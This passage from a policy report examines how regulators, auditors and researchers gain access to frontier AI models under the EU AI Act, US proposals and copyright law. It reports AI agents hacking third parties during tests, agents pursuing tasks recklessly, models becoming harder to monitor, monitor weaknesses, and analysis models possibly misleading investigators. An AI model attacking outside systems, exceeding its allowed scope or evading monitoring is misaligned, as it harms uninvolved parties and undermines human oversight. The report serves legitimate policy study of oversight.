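The Commission planned to start with informal compliance talks, which it called its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It said it might use its formal powers where talks were not sufficient. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit holding the new powers employed only 36 people.

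The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about 10 companies with the most advanced models got questions about security and about 20 got questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* also quotes her as saying that the Commission sent guidance on conducting external evaluations.

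The Commission then turned to two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

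On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen said the Commission received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

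Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, so it had apparently not demanded access to either company's models. Whether it has evaluated any other company's models is unconfirmed.

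The Commission's restraint fits the design of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as meant to escalate in sequence, with requests for information as the foundation. Politics may also play a part, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups called on the Commission to evaluate models and, if necessary, fine developers and remove models from the market. They argued that the strictest duties now depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

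### Models still in testing

The summer's incidents exposed a gap in the AI Act that also matters for access. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews the Act therefore does not cover incidents during testing.

In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

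If the lawyers are right, a developer could keep its most capable model for internal use and refuse to let the AI Office evaluate it. If the official is right, the AI Office could step in after a model escapes, but probably not before. Either way, the AI Office would have the least access to models that nobody outside the company has tested. A court may have to decide the question if the Commission tries to fine either company.

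### The 2026 amendments and high-risk systems

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It seems not to have changed the powers over models, because the European Commission's online text of the Act, current to that date, shows no amendments in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

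The package did strengthen the AI Office's control over AI systems, meaning products built on models. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose developer also made the underlying model and for those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, according to *EU AI Act Update* (Cooper, Hansen and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT appears to qualify on both counts. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people about these systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These powers could help the Office if a developer argued that its filters and system prompt are part of the product, not the model.

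National authorities have a narrower right to see the source code of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Article 74 gives the authorities full access to a system's documentation and training data. They can demand its source code only with a reasoned request, when they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Article 92 does not require such tests first. The right will matter little for now, because the omnibus postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those in regulated products to August 2028.

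The omnibus also created a small duty to give another company access to AI systems. If a business turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the business about known failures and give it "targeted technical access", including for testing, where this helps the business comply. Cooper and colleagues note that a provider that breaches this duty can be fined up to 3% of turnover. Under the original Act, a provider could avoid its duties to such a business by ruling out high-risk uses in advance, and cautious developers will presumably try the same here.

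### The code of practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to try to make them misbehave, but it does not expressly require that outsiders do this. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security calls for outside evaluation before and after release.

Before release, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

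After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to that model's written reasoning, if available. It must also give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. This is an unusually direct commitment to switch safeguards off for outsiders. However, the signatory chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and may give fewer people access to the less protected version. It need not offer this access for a model that is as safe as an earlier one.

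The code also protects these evaluators from "legal or technical retaliation" over their tests or publications, which covers lawsuits and closed accounts. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's rules for reporting flaws, but those rules cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, by comparison, allows disclosure only with the company's permission. The code's protection appears to cover only evaluators whom the company has admitted, so it may not extend to a researcher who tests the public chatbot uninvited.

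Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these clauses. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and it is unconfirmed whether it has signed since.

Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but does not make the code law. A company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. An evaluator who faced retaliation could complain to the AI Office, but she probably could not sue to enforce the code, because the signatory made its promise to the regulator, not to her.

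The AI Office is still working out who counts as a suitable evaluator. It has held a workshop on the subject and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the first requests for information had asked companies how they used outside experts. These requests may matter more to researchers than the power to evaluate, because developers now have to explain their choice of evaluators to a regulator that can fine them.

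### Why a researcher cannot use the power herself

Suppose a university researcher finds signs that a chatbot helps with cyberattacks when users write in a less common language, and the developer refuses to give her a version without filters. She cannot apply under Article 92, and the AI Office does not have to explain to her why it has not opened an evaluation.

According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the formal right to complain belongs to businesses that build products on a general-purpose model. If such a complaint leads to proceedings, the business may give its views before the Commission closes them. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a general complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, so the researcher may be able to send in her evidence. She could also take it to members of the scientific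 panel, most of whom are academics. They might persuade a majority of the panel to issue an alert, and the AI Office could then obtain the access she was denied.

She would not necessarily take part in the tests or learn the results. The implementing regulation does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation. If the Commission appointed her as an expert, she would get access, but she would work on the Commission's questions, and a duty of confidentiality could stop her from publishing much of what she found. A vetted researcher under the Digital Services Act chooses her own question and has to publish her results, but she gets access to data rather than to a model.

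Her subject also matters, because the code requires signatories to examine four systemic risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. That list covers her project on cyberattacks but not a study of whether the same chatbot gives women worse medical advice. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and could cover large-scale discrimination, but the AI Office has 36 people and already has several escaped agents to investigate, so it is unlikely to start with discrimination.

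## Outside auditors of frontier AI in the United States

US federal law has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to demand access to a model. Outside auditors in the United States mostly get access by agreement with the developer, and the agreement determines what they see. That may change, as six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of 2026, and members of Congress have proposed making outside assessment compulsory.

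### What an auditor needs

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires more than prompting a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues agree, but they would audit the whole company, not only the model. They want independent auditors to use non-public evidence to check developers' claims about the safety and security of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems).

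Their main reason is that an accurate test of one model can give a misleading picture of the company. An auditor might find the public chatbot well protected and never learn of a more dangerous version that staff use internally. The findings can also go out of date when the developer changes a filter or a system prompt, even if the model stays the same. Strong account checks on the public service achieve little if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly secured research computer.

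Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each requiring deeper access than the one below. An audit at the first level examines one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor prompts several versions of the model, sees its written reasoning and next-word probabilities, and can turn the safety filters on and off. For most facts about the company, she has to rely on what it tells her. She can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not anything the company has hidden.

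At the second level, the audit lasts for months. The auditor can remove every safeguard, read samples of the training logs and records of past incidents, and interview staff in several departments. She repeats some of the company's own tests to see whether the company described them accurately, and checks that the model she tested is the one customers use. The audit should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that nobody is actively deceiving her.

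The third level gives auditors white-box access to all the company's models for several years and authority to examine any system or decision. Someone other than the company must pay them. The fourth adds short-notice inspections and tamper-evident records, and is meant to catch even determined cheating. It might suit an agreement between the United States and China, for example. In January 2026, the authors thought neither level was feasible yet. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

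They estimate very roughly that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. Even a first-level audit requires the developer to switch off filters and allow generous rate limits, so it can't be done from an ordinary account.

Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, such as Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, so they have an interest in creating demand for audits. But their argument for looking beyond public products is good, and the following summer's incidents supported it, because they happened in internal tests that customers could not have seen.

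### Refusals, disputes and a safe harbour for auditors

If a company withholds access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, and to record the gap in the audit report. An independent mediator would quickly settle disputes over access. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

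Investors and regulators rely on a financial auditor's opinion, so the auditor's reservations matter. Few people rely on AI audits that way yet, so a developer might accept criticism in an audit report rather than open its systems to the auditor. Under one proposal, governments would make audits a condition of their contracts, so developers who refused could lose business. Governments would also settle whether insurers may exclude harm from AI, which could give insurers that cover such harm a reason to ask for audits.

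Like Longpre and colleagues, they support a safe harbour against lawsuits and account suspensions. They add that an auditor earns little compared with the damage a frontier system might cause, or with what a company could claim if her findings hurt its share price, so she might turn down the riskiest systems, which need auditing most. But if the law protected her completely, there might be harms for which neither she nor the developer was liable.

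The proposed protection would cover only auditors who can show that they followed established practice, reported flaws responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, someone could decide afterwards whether an auditor had met these conditions. That avoids the gap in liability but leaves the auditor unsure during the audit whether she is protected. The profession mostly lacks agreed standards, and the uncertainty should shrink once it has them.

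### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting evaluators in the developer's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. The paper focuses on the AI agents that developers use internally to write code and run experiments. The risk from these agents depends on what the company lets them do and how it monitors them, and outsiders can learn little about either by prompting a model.

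METR tried this first, at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one, a bug that left some activity unmonitored, in less than a day. METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The trial covered only part of one system, but it is fairly good evidence that auditors with inside access find weaknesses they would miss by prompting alone.

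Working on site also avoids a security risk, because a remote evaluator needs passwords or keys that work over the internet and could be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its keys in March and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive data in either case, although some had accidentally become accessible. The stolen key worked only for public models, but METR also handles keys to models without their usual safeguards, and the theft of one of those would be much more serious.

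An evaluator working in a developer's office may accidentally learn confidential information, for example by overhearing a conversation about an unrelated project or hearing from an employee what he would never put in writing. To limit such leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, supervision, limits on taking notes away and a waiting period before she may join a competitor. They also warn that a company with too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine her independence.

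Other industries have managed similar problems. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems, and the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. But those inspectors work for public authorities, whereas an embedded AI evaluator is, for now, there at the developer's invitation.

Her rights therefore depend on her contract. Charnock and colleagues want it to cover four subjects:

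- **Access.** The company grants any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must tell her.
- **Security.** The contract sets rules for devices, notes and confidential information.
- **Independence.** She discloses conflicts of interest and keeps editorial control of her report.
- **Legal protection.** The company promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and the contract preserves her rights as a whistleblower.

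The auditor would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and she would say whether the removals affected her conclusions. If the company left serious problems unresolved, she would report them to its board and, in exceptional cases, to the government.

Companies might accept such visits more readily if they could withdraw before publication. The paper discusses this kind of exit clause but acknowledges that it would let a developer suppress bad findings, and it favors a guarantee that developers cannot do so. However, a developer that is free to refuse the whole assessment can also refuse the guarantee.

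Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment. It is unconfirmed whether either team has started work.

### What METR could and could not check at OpenAI

METR made its second visit to a developer after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the July test. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

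They read, or had software read, about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also interfered with the investigators' analysis at first, so the company let them use the model without those filters. METR called this access crucial. OpenAI supplied a version without guardrails as well, and raised their rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. This targeted relaxation of safeguards took no legislation, but it depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill.

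METR could not question the main model behind the attack, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing the model. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to request data and rely on what the company supplied. The first set contained about 285 records that OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 records chosen by a simpler and broader search.

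The agreement also limited METR to examining how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated between 26 June and 13 July. METR could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would probably start with those questions. Agents had misbehaved in similar ways before the agreed period and continued to do so after it, but the agreement excluded those incidents too.

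OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers cannot verify this themselves, but METR was at least free to say it.

Voluntary access can also affect how auditors write their reports. In a footnote to the report, METR wrote that its staff had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions. Still, an auditor with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

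More access would not have solved every problem. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. The copies made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too favourably, and METR could not rule out that the copies had misled it.

### When a test harms someone else

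Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's July test. OpenAI said it ran the test without the filters that normally block risky cyber activity to measure the most its models could do. Auditors ask for unfiltered models for the same reason.

There were other victims. Anthropic's count of break-ins during testing rose to four, and Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic concluded in its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

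These incidents are a serious argument against giving out unfiltered models freely, because a developer can consent to attacks only on its own systems. Brundage and colleagues would not extend their safe harbour to conduct that independently breaks the law, so it would probably not cover an auditor whose agents did what OpenAI's did.

But the developers were running these tests themselves, so the incidents do not show that outsiders are more dangerous than employees. METR said in August that an initial check had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its own evaluations. The sensible response is to require secure test environments and live monitoring no matter who runs the test. The risk comes from agents that can use tools and reach other computers, so it matters little for bias research.

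### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine, each company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a board committee oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

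The AI accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They may therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

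Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that there is no set date by which the auditors must finish. The accord also does not name a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could apparently meet the deadline by hiring a firm and giving it very little access. A published statement of each auditor's access, or of its level of assurance on a scale like the one Brundage and colleagues propose, would make this easier to spot.

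Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments to transparency but said that these go only as far as the companies allow.

### State laws and the bills in Congress

Illinois already requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" under SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section of the law that requires developers to publish a safety framework. This is useful, but a developer might pass the audit by following a weak framework.

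California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. An embedded evaluator's findings could support such a summary, but the reporting duty does not give the evaluator access. It is unconfirmed whether New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, requires an outside audit and, if so, who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens if the developer refuses.

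*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals by members of Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audit could survive.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the bills, in July, after a June draft that covered developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The July version would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With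 doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and it is unconfirmed whether these provisions survive.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

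| Instrument | Binding? | Who picks the auditor | Access specified | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | The company | None reported | No legal penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | The company hires a third party | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| California SB 53, internal-use reports | Yes | No auditor involved | A summary for the state | Unconfirmed |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not law | Government licenses assessors; who chooses among them is unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Civil or criminal penalties for non-compliance, but unconfirmed for refusing access |
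| MONITOR Act | Not law | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Presumably no approval to release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Not law | Government evaluators; selection unconfirmed | A place inside the company; details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates support auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That support may not extend to the details, since a developer that welcomes an auditor it hires could easily object to one the government sends.

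The choice between the bills also affects which models auditors could examine. If the MONITOR Act works as its supporters intend, a developer that wants to sell a model will have a strong reason to cooperate. But the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule about releases might never have applied to it. Government evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of examining it before July.

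## What carries over from copyright, and who should decide access disputes

The evaluators in the American bills would work for the government or a licensed organisation, and the auditors under the White House accord will work for the companies. Neither the bills nor the accord gives uninvited researchers access. The access they can get elsewhere depends on which barrier blocks them and who has power over it.

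| Regime | What blocks the tester | Meaning of "yield" | Who decides | Main conditions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemption | Ban on circumvention | Immunity | Librarian of Congress, on the Register's advice | Lawful use; harm caused by the ban itself | No liability under section 1201 for three years |
| US lawsuits over safeguards | Circumvention, contract and hacking claims | Immunity, if the court reads the law narrowly | Federal judges | Varies by claim | Dismissal of the claim |
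| European and British lock rules | Lock on a protected work | Duty to open | Minister, regulator or court | Listed exception; lawful access already | Order to supply the means of use |
| Company safe harbours | Terms of service | Immunity, seldom toleration | The developer | Good faith; reporting; often secrecy | Promise not to sue |
| Verified-access programmes | Cybersecurity filters | Opening by choice, not duty | The developer | Identity; approved purpose | Looser filters |
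| Criminal-law defences | Hacking and content offences | Immunity | Legislators, prosecutors, courts or a minister | From good faith to named authorisation | No charge or no conviction |
| EU Digital Services Act | Company's control of its data | Duty to open | National coordinator | Research body; systemic risk; necessity | Binding request for data |
| EU AI Act | Any safeguard that impedes an evaluation | Duty to open | European Commission | Access suited to the evaluation | Access for the Commission's own testers |
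| US audits | Lack of inside access | Mostly opening by choice | Mostly the company | Terms of the contract | A report, perhaps with gaps noted |

No regime in the table clearly forces a developer to let an uninvited researcher keep prompting its live model. The EU's code of practice and the Berlin order that lifted X's quota for one research group come close, but the code protects only evaluators the company has admitted, and the order concerned posts that already existed.

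### Protecting a work and protecting the public

A copyright lock mainly protects the copyright owner's income. The owner can waive that protection for anyone, and if a publisher gives a library an unencrypted copy, nobody else has much reason to object. Some AI safeguards, such as payment tiers and most rate limits, similarly protect the developer's revenue and computing capacity, so a rule could fairly require the developer to relax them for a researcher who pays for what she uses.

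A filter that blocks instructions for biological weapons protects the public, so neither the developer's consent nor its refusal can settle whether a tester should get past it. British law already applies this principle to child abuse images, which stay illegal even if the developer asked for the test. In copyright law the owner's authorisation is decisive, but that rule should not carry over to safeguards of this kind.

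Copyright's necessity requirement carries over better. Under Article 6(4), a rightholder has to help only as far as the exception requires. An AI access order could likewise grant only the access needed to answer the research question, such as a higher rate limit instead of an unfiltered model, or an interface for running analyses instead of a copy of the weights.

### Asking a question and breaking a lock

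Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, agree with the Register that a guardrail hardly looks like an access control. They also considered section 1201(b), which protects measures that stop people from exercising a copyright owner's rights, such as copying. A guardrail does not seem to fit there either, because a user who gets a forbidden answer has not exercised any right of the developer's. Section 1201(b) also bans only the supply of circumvention tools. According to *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), Congress did not ban circumvention itself in that section because it reasoned that copyright law already prohibits the infringement that might follow.

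The word "jailbreaking" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. *Cheap Reverse Engineering* notes that courts have upheld the use of section 1201 against jailbreaking to install third-party apps. That kind of jailbreaking changes a device so it runs software its maker had blocked. Jailbreaking a chatbot with a prompt doesn't change its software.

A legislature that wanted to protect filters would therefore need a new definition of circumvention, which would be hard to write. A nurse might explain her job after a chatbot refuses to discuss a lethal dose, an attacker might pretend to be a nurse, and a tester might do the same to see what happens. All three might type the same words. Wybitul (2025) argues that most requests fall into a grey zone, where the same output is harmful or harmless depending on who asked and why. A definition based on the wording of the prompt would cover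 the nurse as well as the attacker. The law would have to depend on purpose, which the definition in section 1201 does not mention.

### Copies, servers and self-help

An American copyright exemption lets people bypass a technical lock themselves. This works for a car, a disc or a phone because the user already has the thing she wants to unlock. It would also work for a downloadable model, because the tester can remove the trained refusals on her own computer and needs only an assurance that nobody will sue her.

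A researcher studying a hosted chatbot can do nothing by herself once the developer closes her account. The European approach, in which the owner has to supply the means, is a better starting point, but Article 6(4) helps only people who already have lawful access. An AI rule would need another way to decide who qualifies. The Digital Services Act offers one, because coordinators look at a researcher's independence, project and security arrangements instead of what she has bought.

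### Who is hurt when someone abuses an exception

If someone abuses a copyright exemption, the owner loses sales, and money can usually make up the loss. Someone who abuses access to an unfiltered AI model might injure people with no connection to the developer or the test. Copyright law can therefore let a court decide afterward whether someone acted in good faith, but for dangerous subjects, somebody has to vet the tester before access is given.

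For research on bias or offensive text, it is probably enough to check the tester's conduct afterwards. Longpre and colleagues would withhold protection from a tester if a later investigation showed that she had not kept to reasonable methods. Brundage and colleagues modelled their safe harbour on rules that reduce an organisation's penalties if it finds its own violations through audits, discloses them promptly and corrects them. That model protects the person who carries out an audit and also rewards the developer for allowing it.

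A developer may also face consequences for a bypass it did not cause. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and that the Commerce Department then used an export law to shut down access to two models. A developer that fears such a response has a reason to keep testers out, or at least to keep their results quiet.

An access order could also expose a developer to criminal liability. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer could point to its safeguards as evidence that it did not intend a crime committed with a jailbroken model. It could hardly make that argument if it had switched the safeguards off itself to comply with the order. A duty to open an AI model to testers should therefore protect the developer from liability for what they do with it, at least if the developer followed the order's security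 conditions.

### Bans on tools, and published research

Section 1201's exemptions cover acts of circumvention but not the distribution of tools. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls this a significant remaining problem for people who study online platforms, though it also says there is a good argument that much bias research bypasses no technical measure. For AI, a ban on distributing tools could be worse because the tool and the finding are often the same. A paper on a jailbreak usually prints the prompt, which any reader can paste into a chatbot. If the law treated prompting as circumvention, the paper itself might be an illegal tool.

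Researchers had a similar fear soon after Congress passed section 1201. In 2001 the computer scientist Edward Felten told a court that the section could deter research throughout computer security. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* summarises one of his examples, in which a seismologist might conceivably violate the section by publishing her own research, because his work on sound waves overlapped with seismology.

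The American right to free speech might not remove this risk. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes a 2022 ruling that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act may make it harder to express things in code, but only incidentally, because the Act does not target expression. A jailbreak prompt can be an ordinary English sentence, and a ban on printing one is harder to describe as incidental, so a court might well treat it differently from code.

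A narrower ban would avoid the question. It could cover businesses like the one Microsoft says it found, which allegedly supplied software along with stolen access, but not publications. For publications, a short delay would be more proportionate. The EU's code of practice normally lets a company delay publication by no more than 30 business days, which gives the company time to respond without making the paper illegal.

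### Three-year classes and models that change monthly

The current American round of copyright exemptions began on 9 June 2026, and the exemptions will take effect in October 2027, about 16 months later. Evidence about AI systems can go out of date in that time. In the previous round, supporters and the Register discussed tests of Claude 2 and Google's Bard. By the time the final rule appeared, Anthropic had replaced Claude 2 and Google had renamed Bard.

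This matters much more for access than for immunity. A researcher seeking access needs a decision about a particular model while the developer still offers it. Immunity can apply to a class defined by a purpose and a set of conditions, as in the exemption for security research, so it can cover models that nobody has built yet.

A three-year term also makes protection less secure. Only one existing exemption, for repairing medical devices, has to go through the full process again in this round. Its renewal had drawn one supporting comment and four opposing ones, according to Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. An AI exemption that developers disliked could easily meet the same opposition every three years. But regular review would suit the list of subjects that require advance vetting, since an answer that is dangerous from one generation of models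 may be harmless once the information is widely available. A slow cycle could set those general conditions if someone else decides individual cases quickly.

### Proposals to ban the defeat of AI safeguards

It is unconfirmed whether anyone has proposed a general ban on defeating AI safeguards that exempts research. The closest bill in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It targets foreign companies that send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 22 April 2026, according to CNAS (2026). Its progress since then is unconfirmed.

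The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The extraction must also involve getting around "technical, contractual, or other access controls", using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs. Unlike section 1201, the bill therefore gives a contract term the same status as a technical lock.

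The consequences are less severe than in copyright law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require government assessments of extraction attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The bill covers only foreign persons and entities, so American researchers are outside its scope. Any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern", not just those from China or Russia.

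The bill's definition could unintentionally cover a research team at a French university. Suppose the team collects a chatbot's answers in bulk and uses them to train a small program that recognises dangerous medical advice. That program is arguably "another AI model", and the chatbot's terms may forbid such training. The bill would let officials infer the team's purpose from how many queries it sends, how much they concentrate on one capability and its coordinated use of several accounts, all of which are normal in a large study. The team would fall outside the definition if it complied with the developer's terms, got the developer's express authorisation or qualified for a "permitted exception", which the bill's definitions do not explain.

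Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that private contracts vary, change often and forbid much that is harmless. She would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities, and would add safe harbours for academic research and security testing to the statute. Her definition is much better for the French team, which would have committed fraud only if it had lied to get its accounts. The Center for Data Innovation, which published her article, also warns that rules against distillation could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking. The Institute for Law & AI questions the common assumption that distillation is theft.

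State legislators have instead sought to regulate developers. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills and laws. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour. The project suggests that duties to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may still lead developers to make their filters stricter, though it says this is an inference. It recommends Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which covers only unauthorised access, and a clause saying that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test.

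That clause would help someone who uses a model to test a hospital's network with the hospital's permission. It would do less for someone who tests the model itself without the developer's permission, and any developer could still choose to refuse.

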